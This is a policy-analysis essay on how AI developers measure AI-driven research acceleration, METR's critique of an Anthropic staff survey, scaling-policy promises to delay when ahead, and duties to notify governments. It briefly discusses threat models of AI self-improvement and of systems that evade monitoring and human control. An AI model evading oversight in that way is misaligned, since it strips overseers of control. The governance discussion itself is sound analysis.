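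| Meta | AI can do a senior research engineer's work, or progress becomes substantially faster | New capabilities could appear faster than Meta can evaluate them | No |

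## How developers measure their own acceleration: the 2026 disclosures

A research automation threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a company has crossed it. So far, companies have mostly judged this themselves, using their own data. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much AI was speeding up their research, which gave outsiders a first look at how companies do this.

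### What Anthropic assessed in February

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes harms that closely match the argument about a runaway lead. It says that automated research under human control could disrupt the balance of power within and between nations. Its example is an authoritarian regime that gains a "self-reinforcing lead" in AI and uses it to wage war and watch its citizens. Anthropic says it is most concerned about lasting changes in the global balance of power, which could put several times as much value at stake as any other threat the report covers, including new biological weapons.

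Anthropic reasons that Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, was far from automating research, so the risk was very low for the time being, however bad the harm might be. It doesn't analyse how far ahead it is, how a rival might respond, or what its own leaders could do with an advantage. This is a fair shortcut while models can't automate research, but it doesn't show how Anthropic would assess a lead once they can.

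Anthropic's method would make a lead hard to detect. It assesses each risk twice, first as what its models add to the danger from other developers' models, and then as the danger if every developer had models and practices like its own. The second assessment assumes that no developer has a lead. The first could account for one, but Anthropic only repeats the same argument about limited capabilities.

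When Anthropic discusses its position in the industry, it mostly treats it as a benefit. It argues that staying at the frontier gives it credibility with policymakers and lets it develop safety practices that others can copy. It also worries about helping other developers move faster, since they might train on Claude's outputs or learn its methods without adopting comparable safeguards. Anthropic describes a lead as dangerous only when an authoritarian regime holds it, and a footnote lists preserving democracies' lead over such regimes among the ways that faster AI development might reduce risk.

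Its evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research was of three kinds:

- **Task tests:** The model solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems and came close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal research suite. On another it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 below which Anthropic would have ruled out that it matched an entry-level researcher.
- **A staff survey:** Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model, with better tools, would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none thought so. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ran from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100.
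- **The capability trend:** Progress seemed to have been fairly steady for about a year, though Anthropic had low confidence in this.

The internal tests could no longer show that Opus 4.6 fell short of an entry-level researcher, so the conclusion depended mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

### METR's objections to the survey

METR reviewed this part of the report in March and April. Anthropic gave METR access to an internal review, some results from its monitoring for acceleration, the survey questions and details of follow-up conversations. METR could also question staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but allowed METR to publish it without redactions.

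METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research and that the risk of catastrophe was very low, even if every developer had similar models. But it was unsure whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction of research, progress could still accelerate massively. This matters especially for a lead, which starts growing as soon as one company's research speeds up. By the earlier formula, if a company's research becomes 1.5 times faster and its rival takes a year to match that speed, the gap grows by six months of ordinary progress.

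METR also wanted an argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research will be automated before other dangerous fields, though it thought the assumption was probably right.

METR's most detailed criticism concerned the survey. The lowest answer that staff could choose was "unlikely within three months", which covered every probability below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with only those five and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but it pointed out that people may give safer answers in a conversation than in a survey. It also found that one of the five never answered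 the question directly, and that Anthropic counted that person as a no.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its introduction told staff that the survey would help rule the threshold in or out, and the questions in its main table were about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR has run controlled trials of how AI affects programmers and doubts that people judge such effects accurately.

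METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Evidence from public use can't exist for a model that a company uses only internally, which is the kind of model most likely to produce a hidden lead.

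METR recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally and letting staff give an exact probability. It also asked for earlier warning signs, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency or in how much the company spends on each input to research. Survey answers about replacing researchers might not change until replacement was close, whereas rising efficiency could reveal an acceleration while people were still doing much of the work.

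### More code, more agents and faster progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported more dramatic figures in June. According to the paper, the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below fourfold.

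OpenAI followed in September with *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced that the company had built the "research intern" it had promised a year earlier. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday its research staff put in, up from less than one before June. Kahn described this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends all night on a failed approach adds as much to the figure as one that makes a discovery in the same time. At eight hours to a workday, 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work.

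OpenAI's other figures suggest that much of the work still depended on people. Agents devoted only a minimal fraction of their output to high-level planning. More than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI also had far more computing power than in 2025, so AI may not account for all of the increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these numbers, because the work hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

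By April, in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could make the code that trains a small model run about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But if running such code takes up a tenth of a project, even an infinite speed-up would shorten the project by only a tenth.

Computing power holds progress back as well. Suppose, as in Cotra's estimate, that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Suppose also that half of ordinary progress comes from better algorithms and half from adding chips, which more labour doesn't speed up. Then:

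**Overall pace = (1 + √gain in labour) ÷ 2**

A fourfold gain in research labour doubles the pace of algorithmic progress but makes overall progress only 1.5 times faster. The table applies the formula to the published figures, treating each as if it were a true gain in research labour.

| Published figure | Implied pace of overall progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's February survey: output doubled | 1.2 times normal |
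| Anthropic's March poll: four times the output | 1.5 times normal |
| OpenAI in August: 3.1 agent-workdays on top of each human one | 1.5 times normal |
| Anthropic's second quarter: eight times the code | 1.9 times normal |

These results are probably too high, since the raw figures exaggerate the gain and faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. They would be too low if labour can replace computing power more easily than the formula assumes, and Whitfill and Wu's contradictory estimates don't settle whether it can. Either way, Anthropic's staff could honestly report a fourfold gain while the company denied that progress had doubled. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Mythos Preview's safety documentation, Anthropic drew the same distinction when it released the model.

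A test for doubled progress needs to separate the effect of AI from everything else that was improving, and neither company's figures do this. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* points out that Anthropic did not say how much of its models' recent gains came from AI and how much from chips, data and human-led research.

### The August report and Model 2

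Anthropic's next Risk Report came out on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July. It disclosed Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than anything Anthropic had released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff were using it heavily for coding and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic judged that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

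Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. In February it had called this risk both "low" and "very low", but it was now less confident because its most concrete task tests "no longer capture increases" in what its models can do.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, is the most detailed public account of the August report. Anthropic had introduced a harder test, CoBench, which asks a model to find the root causes of real problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. It thinks a model that scored about 85 per cent could replace its research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3, and Model 2 scored 62.8.

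How close this is to the threshold depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Model 2 gained 12.5 points over Mythos 5, and two more gains of that size would pass 85. It gained only 8 points over Mythos Preview, so passing 85 would take three more gains of that size. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the abilities of a model built for internal research. If so, a general index could miss the abilities that matter most for a runaway lead.

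The index also showed the Mythos models several months ahead of the earlier trend, but Anthropic believed that AI had not caused the jump. This belief affects whether the jump counts towards the threshold, and the public cannot check it.

Anthropic described a doubled pace of progress as a possible early warning of a much larger acceleration. In the scenario that concerns it most, a single year brings gains equivalent to increasing computing power by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion. If an ordinary year's gains are equivalent to a ninefold increase, as in Anthropic's example, that year would bring three to ten ordinary years of progress.

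The list of harms was almost the same as in February, and its example of a dangerous lead was still an authoritarian regime. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic barely discusses what would go wrong after AI starts building AI, and that its planned safeguards do nothing about concentrated power. The question of Anthropic's own lead came from ChrisGPT, an analyst quoted by Axios. OpenAI was delaying Astra at the time, and ChrisGPT thought Anthropic would probably reach AGI first if it was the only developer that didn't pause internally.

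### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic's independent trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when the report came out. Anthropic did ask Mythos 5 to review it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model had access to internal chat channels, documents and code. It could therefore check sources that most human reviewers never see, but its review was not independent because Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own product.

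METR later found that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by mid-July, which differed from the company's own judgement for that period. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold. The published evidence doesn't show whether its research had sped up further by then or the company had been slow to recognise an acceleration that had already happened.

Such a judgement can lean in the company's favour without anyone falsifying anything. Anthropic chose the 0.6 and 85 per cent marks, which staff to survey and whom to ask again. It also decided what had caused the Mythos jump and, in July, which earlier period to use as the baseline. Each choice may be defensible, but a company with investors and customers has an interest in the answer. The choice of statistic can also decide the result. In the formula above, the fourfold gain from the March poll puts progress well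 below double the normal pace, while the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff have reported informally puts it at 2.2 times.

Anthropic's announcement in November is evidence that companies don't always act on such an interest, though the evidence is weaker because crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to slow down. Mowshowitz expects companies to rewrite or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to act early if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed it. That may lead to sensible decisions, but it leaves them to the company's judgement, which a promise made in advance was supposed to limit.

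Developers have an incentive to declare other milestones reached. OpenAI set the goal of building a research intern, defined it, measured it and then announced success on time. That announcement is likely to attract investors and recruits, whereas declaring that its models had reached the Critical level would oblige OpenAI to stop development. A company could therefore judge its progress towards an automated researcher generously while demanding strong evidence before calling that progress dangerous, using much the same data.

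Companies could reduce this problem by publishing their survey questions, baseline and pass mark before they train a model, and letting an outside body choose whom to ask. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October partly achieved this, despite the company's heavy redactions.

### Which measures an outsider could check

Public benchmarks are the easiest measure to check, but they cover released models and are becoming too easy for the most capable ones. METR found that Mythos Preview could work on tasks lasting at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Outsiders can't run any benchmark on Model 2 unless Anthropic lets them.

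An auditor could confirm how much code a company merges or how long its agents run, but these figures are the least informative about progress. Spending is more useful because it would show how much of an acceleration came from extra chips, though it can also mislead if it covers only part of a company. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power used for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models, and OpenAI's figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. An outsider who saw only the Astra figure would have assumed a sharp slowdown.

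Algorithmic efficiency is probably the best measure of the speed-up itself. A reviewer could ask how the computing power a company's newest methods need to match a year-old model compares with what that model originally took, and repeat a small training run to test the answer. This requires deep access to methods the company wants to keep secret, though the reviewer could protect them by publishing only the final ratio. Someone would still have to work out how much of the improvement came from AI.

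None of these would measure a lead unless two companies used the same method. Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code can't be compared with OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays, and a foreign government can't use either to work out how far behind it is. OpenAI says it wants shared standards for measuring progress towards automated research and a legal requirement for companies to track that progress publicly. A single reviewer with access to several companies could estimate the gaps between them without revealing anyone's methods.

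### Whether publishing the figures helps

Anthropic and OpenAI say they publish these figures so that people can prepare. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Axios that it is best to "give people a sense of what's coming" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). OpenAI argues that democracies cannot govern powerful AI without an informed public debate. Without such disclosures, almost nobody outside Anthropic would know that Model 2 existed.

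Some readers found the figures alarming. *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an influential American institute, agreed with Anthropic's warning and added that the company had understated the risks. The day after the August report appeared, *Welcome to August 15 2026*, an issue of the newsletter The Innermost Loop, relayed a prediction that "2027 is the takeoff". The prediction was based on a few scores from CoBench, a test that only Anthropic can run.

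Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access to models and large budgets for running them could help leading companies pull further ahead. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and one at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, those amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. A rival would have to pay those prices for models that OpenAI runs at cost, and it could not buy the unreleased ones at all. The rival might conclude that it should spend much more, or that it can't catch up by ordinary means.

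Anthropic accepts that showing what is possible and profitable attracts investment to the whole industry. Mowshowitz thinks developers also push harder when they are behind, and that this has had a large effect on OpenAI in particular. It is hard to tell how much the published figures add to these pressures, since a strong new model would have a similar effect without them.

The figures companies publish may be a poor compromise, because they are striking enough to worry a rival but too vague to show how large the lead is. More precise figures could calm a rival that had overestimated the leader's speed-up, if it believed them. But if the speed-up were large, precise and credible figures would alarm a rival more.

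## Promises to slow down when ahead

A leader could also try to calm its rivals by promising in advance to hold back. Anthropic has published a promise about what it would do if it got far ahead, and OpenAI has published one about what it would do if another project did.

### Anthropic's lead clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors, and version 3.4 still has it. One entry, headed "Anthropic in the lead", has four parts:

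1. **A model past the threshold:** Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a model that crosses its research automation threshold.
2. **No close competitor:** Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model".
3. **Delay:** Anthropic will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one.
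4. **Release:** The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic may be close to meeting the first condition. In November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though Zinner notes that the company called this assessment uncertain.

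The second condition probably isn't met, because Anthropic would struggle to claim clear evidence that no competitor was near. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had just credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

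The duty begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence of a lead but ends when Anthropic stops believing it has one, so it is easier to end than to trigger. Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "significant." It also doesn't say whether an existing model could keep doing research during the delay, which matters a great deal if that research is widening the lead.

A separate entry covers close races. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match their precautions and delay if necessary. This commitment does not apply if even one of those competitors is careless. Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay in the situation *AI 2027* describes, where the leader has a close rival and little reason to trust the rival's precautions.

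### Leads of two months, twelve months and unknown size

The release condition limits how long the clause can hold Anthropic back:

**Longest required delay = calendar lead − smallest lead that counts as significant**

The table assumes that Anthropic considers three months the smallest significant lead, and that it needs four months to produce its safety argument.

| Anthropic's lead | Does the duty begin? | Longest delay it could require | Delay in this example |
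|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | No | None | None |
| Twelve months | Yes, if the evidence is clear | Nine months | Four months |
| Unknown | No | None | None |

With a two-month lead, Anthropic could go ahead without the safety argument. Even if it counted any lead as significant, the clause would give it only two of the four months it needed.

If Anthropic has a twelve-month lead and finishes the argument in four months, it resumes with an eight-month lead. But if the argument would take 18 months, Anthropic could resume after nine without having finished it. The delay might be even shorter if the rival speeds up. If the rival automates its research three months into the delay and becomes five times faster, it would do the remaining nine months of work in less than two. The lead would then no longer be significant, and Anthropic could resume almost at once.

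The most common case may be that a developer doesn't know how large its lead is. Anthropic might think there is a 60 per cent chance that it is a year ahead and a 40 per cent chance that a secretive competitor is two months behind. It would then have no duty to delay, because it lacks clear evidence of a large lead, even though it is probably far ahead. It would also have little reason to look for evidence that would create that duty.

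A rule with the opposite default would require a delay unless Anthropic had clear evidence of a close competitor. Karnofsky (2026), who now works at Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy, argues against commitments of this type in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky points out that it is very hard to know what competitors' internal models can do, so a promise to pause for lack of evidence might commit the company to a major sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea. Karnofsky says the existing competitor commitments are an attempt to signal intentions, and thinks both their benefits and their downsides are fairly small.

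In all three cases, the clause treats a lead as time that can be used for safety work. If Anthropic had its safety argument ready on the first day, it could keep the whole twelve months and immediately use the model to help develop its successor. The argument would have to address risks from customers, thieves, insiders and the AI systems themselves, but not how a rival might react to the lead or what Anthropic might do with it. A company that considered its lead harmful would have a reason to slow down even with perfect safeguards, and wouldn't treat losing the lead as a reason to speed up again.

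A developer that slowed down while ahead would shrink its lead, making the lead less dangerous as a side effect. A rival couldn't rely on this, though, because it wouldn't know when the delay would end.

### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

In April 2018, when it was a small nonprofit laboratory, OpenAI promised in its Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It worried that the last stage of building AGI might become a race with no time for safety. It planned to settle the details case by case, and suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

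Keeping this promise would remove a competitor from the race, which should let the leader take more care. But it would also strengthen the leader by giving it OpenAI's researchers and perhaps its computing power, which would increase the danger that a few people gain unaccountable power. OpenAI addresses this danger elsewhere in the Charter, where it promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but its Preparedness Framework has no equivalent promise.

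The two companies' promises would work well together. If OpenAI stopped competing with Anthropic, Anthropic would be more likely to have a clear lead, and would then have to delay until it had a strong safety argument. But Google and others would still be competing, and OpenAI would have to decide that Anthropic was both ahead and careful. It could easily find reasons to doubt that Anthropic was careful. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

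OpenAI appears never to have invoked the promise. It came closest in November 2023, when, according to press reports, its board approached Anthropic about a merger after dismissing Altman. The board was responding to a crisis in OpenAI's leadership, not judging that Anthropic was about to build AGI. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website after the company restructured in 2025, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't repeat the promise. If the company's leaders are right that AI research could be fully automated by 2028, the two-year condition could already be close to being met, but no one outside the company is responsible for deciding when it applies.

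### Why these promises are hard to believe

A company that promises to slow down has much the same problem as the rising state in the preventive war model. The company may be sincere today, but its rivals have to guess what it will want once it is stronger.

Anthropic also decides whether its own conditions apply: whether a model is past the threshold, whether the evidence about competitors is clear, and whether its lead is still significant. Outsiders can dispute its measurements of its own research, but they know even less about how it compares itself with competitors.

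Anthropic can also change the promise with its board's approval. Under its rules, it only has to publish a new version of the policy by the day that version takes effect, so it could delete the lead clause and resume development on the same day. A required notice period of, say, three months would give staff, governments and competitors time to object.

The temptation to break the promise also grows as research speeds up. At a fivefold speed-up, a developer that pauses for three months gives up what would be 15 months of progress at the ordinary pace. But a developer that is a year ahead can wait three months and still be first. A large lead therefore makes the promise easier to keep if the company mainly fears being overtaken, but harder if it mainly wants what the next model could do.

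### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic has already withdrawn a stronger promise. Its original policy implied that it would pause whenever it couldn't keep risks acceptable, whether or not it was ahead. Williams and Freund describe how this commitment weakened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it broadened the exception to cover any less careful competitor, and in February 2026 it dropped the commitment.

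Besides the danger that careless competitors would take over, Karnofsky gives several reasons for the change:

- **The safeguards were out of reach.** The old policy seemed to require protection against attackers backed by states within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar.
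- **The promise distorted risk assessment.** Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very damaging pause, so staff felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable judgements, but says the pressure was real.
- **A pause might not have alarmed anyone.** Anthropic could be unable to show that a risk was low long before it could show that the risk was high. In May 2025 it strengthened its protections against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

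Karnofsky concludes that a pause in such a period would make Anthropic look deluded and encourage its competitors. He thinks some companies would treat it as an opportunity rather than pause too. He still thinks a pause by one company could be right in some future circumstances, but doesn't think anyone can specify those circumstances well enough in advance. In April 2026, Anthropic added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

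Critics object to the breach of trust as much as to the new policy. In a long comment on Karnofsky's post, one critic writes that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment, and that they dismissed the critic's warnings that its security goals were unachievable. The policy always allowed revisions, but the critic says that people who predicted this one were often dismissed or insulted. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

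Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible sign of serious danger, and that there will be less alarm if the company instead reports high risk and carries on. They also worry that other developers will weaken their promises. Even so, they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow.

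Karnofsky's case against impossible promises is convincing. The lead clause also avoids the main problem with the old promise, since it applies only when no careless competitor is close enough to take over. But it could distort judgement in a new way. Anthropic's staff used to be under pressure to find that a model was below a threshold, and would instead be under pressure to find that a competitor was close behind, which is easier to believe because competitors' best models are secret.

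The removal also shows that a promise to slow down may be easy to drop when it matters. Karnofsky says changing the policy took a year of effort, and he denies that Anthropic can revise its commitments at any time. But there was no emergency that year, and a board that thought an enormous advantage depended on the next few weeks could move much faster.

### What a delay would cost

Both companies are under considerable financial pressure. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed quarterly revenue of $17 billion, an operating loss of $567 million, and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing. At $17 billion a quarter, those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing, and a delay wouldn't cancel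 them.

Anthropic's revenue had grown 47 per cent from the previous quarter. If it kept growing at that rate, a delay that pushed all of the growth back by six weeks would reduce revenue in a $25 billion quarter to about $21 billion. A six-month delay would reduce revenue at any later date to less than half of what it would otherwise have been. These estimates probably overstate the loss, because Anthropic can go on selling its existing models and such fast growth can't last. They still show why a nine-month delay under the lead clause would be far harder to accept than a delay of a few weeks.

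OpenAI may have even less room to slow down. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. A company losing that much depends on investors who expect it to grow. If OpenAI stopped competing and started to assist another developer, it would have to explain to those investors how their money would now be used.

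Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its leaders now answer to many more shareholders. However, it is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Investors also don't always punish caution. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the company announced a training delay on 30 November. The shares may have risen for other reasons, and shareholders who welcome six weeks of extra security work might feel differently about a nine-month delay.

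### Who could hold a company to its promise

**Trustees and directors** have the clearest authority to insist on a delay. Under Anthropic's policy, the board and the independent trust must both explicitly approve a Risk Report if the marginal risk argument is a major part of the decision to go ahead. If Anthropic is far ahead, it can't use that argument, so the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer can approve the report alone. The formal check is therefore weaker when Anthropic has a large lead than when it is in a close race. Anthropic could fix this by requiring the trust to agree before the company decides that it has no significant lead or that its safety argument is strong enough.

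Directors might still fail under pressure, as OpenAI's board did in 2023, and the trust depends largely on the company for information about competitors.

Outside reviewers could help with that. Anthropic's rules exclude reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or who are related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there. The company is also supposed to avoid reviewers whose success depends entirely on continued work with companies like it. METR takes no payment for its assessments and relies on donations, but AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR could lose some of that access if it annoys those companies.

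Donations can also create a conflict of interest. Karnofsky warns that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company. The share offering probably makes this worse, because those employees can now sell their shares more easily. Funding reviewers through a pool that no company or employee controls would help.

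Such reviewers could improve the lead clause considerably if they worked with several developers. METR has tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI for years. If both companies let it see their internal models, it could tell Anthropic whether OpenAI was close. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but that review doesn't cover whether Anthropic's judgements were right.

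Staff are most likely to notice that a company is avoiding its promise. Anthropic lets them report violations anonymously and choose among recipients, and it promises to protect them from retaliation. It will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees must see each full Risk Report. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance saw it, but Anthropic narrowed the group to protect sensitive information.

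These protections work best when a rule is clear. An employee can report that a required test was skipped, but would find it much harder to prove that the company wrongly judged a competitor to be close. Staff who own shares would also lose money if a long delay hurt the company. Some have left anyway, which can warn the public but also removes critics from the company. Jacob Coxon, who resigned over safety, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

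### Delays and warnings as evidence of sincerity

A company can also make its promises more believable by giving something up now. In November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next generation of models from that month to January, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Constantin reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that block misuse. It was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety work.

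These measures affect a lead differently. Postponing training delays the next generation of models, and a six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Pausing releases costs revenue but doesn't slow research inside the company. It may even widen the gap between the AI that Anthropic can use and the AI available to everyone else. Moving staff away from building models slows research less as AI systems take over more of the work.

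The delay is still evidence against Karnofsky's prediction that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. It doesn't show that the lead clause works, because Anthropic did not say it was acting under that clause. It was also a one-off decision, and a company willing to delay for six weeks may not be willing to do so for nine months.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise has the same weakness as the lead clause, since it depends entirely on what the company believes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts rather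 than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that its warnings about its own product are some evidence of sincerity, because most companies avoid giving them. The warnings have also hurt it politically. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that they have led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" and attempted regulatory capture. A company that cared only about profit might have preferred to say less and avoid these accusations.

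But a warning can also be an advertisement. When a company announces that its systems may soon transform the balance of power, it also tells investors that it is winning and governments that they need its cooperation. An ambitious company could make the same announcement as a worried one, so the announcement is evidence of worry only to the extent that a worried company is more likely to make it.

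Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be worried or ambitious, and that a worried company would delay a model 80 per cent of the time and an ambitious one 40 per cent. After seeing a delay, the observer should put the chance that the company is worried at 67 per cent. If delays raise the share price, an ambitious company has more reason to delay. If its probability of delaying rises to 70 per cent, seeing a delay should move the observer only from 50 to 53 per cent. The rise in Anthropic's shares may therefore have made its delay weaker evidence that the company was worried, even though it also made the delay easier to afford.

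Claims in a prospectus deserve somewhat more trust than claims in an essay, because investors can sue over material falsehoods. This legal risk makes it less likely that Anthropic invented its claim to have met the research threshold, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic made the claim as a warning, a legal precaution or a selling point.

Anthropic comes closest to admitting that its own lead does harm when Amodei writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Amodei presents this as a tradeoff, because being ahead also helps Anthropic influence other companies. Accepting that tradeoff gives Anthropic a reason to protect its lead, while the lead clause would require it to use some of that lead for safety.

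## Telling governments that research has been automated

A promise to slow down is easier to rely on if a government knows when it should apply. Governments can demand documents and enforce rules only for models they know about, and a model that a company uses only for its own research has no customers who could reveal it. Most duties to tell governments about AI concern accidents, crimes or new products, so they don't require a company to report that its research department has become twice as fast.

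### What the companies have promised

Anthropic once made the clearest promise. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, committed it to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than its basic standard. Both research thresholds in that version required stronger security, so research ability alone would have triggered a notice, starting with a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic also had to treat a model as past a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was well below it, so the notice could have come earlier. A footnote added that if Anthropic didn't release a model to the public, it expected to share its test details with the government instead of publishing a summary.

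The promise had no deadline, named no agency, and used the same trigger for every kind of danger. That month, Anthropic strengthened its protections because of biological and chemical weapons. If Anthropic had then told officials only that a model needed more than the basic standard, they could not have known from that whether automated research was the reason.

Version 3.4 has no clause about notifying any government that research has been automated. Anthropic promises to share with policymakers its analysis of the most worrying routes to new biological and chemical weapons, but makes no such promise about automated research. It does promise to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use could pose research or misalignment risks well beyond those it has already analysed publicly.

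The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its own finding, which may be long after the change. Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold almost four months after the date by which METR thinks it may have done so. A company working at double the normal pace would make almost eight months of ordinary progress in that time. The August Risk Report had already made many of the underlying facts public, so the delay mainly affected the company's conclusion that it had met the threshold.

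Google aims to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches one of its critical capability levels, which include both of its research thresholds, and poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety. Sharing the information must also help to make frontier AI safer. If Google considers its safeguards adequate, it can automate its research completely without telling anyone. It doesn't specify which country's authorities it would tell, or by when. The information it might share would be useful, since it could include test results and plans for reducing the risk.

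Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the external reporting process begins after an incident, and successful research isn't an incident. OpenAI investigates, determines whether a law or voluntary commitment calls for a report, and sends any required report by the legal deadline. The framework treats self-improvement only as a way in which people could lose control of a model, and it covers internal models only when they might get around oversight. Its highest tier for loss of control describes a system that outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and that monitoring can't reliably catch if it evades human control. An equally capable system that was easy to monitor wouldn't fit this description, though it could give OpenAI the same lead.

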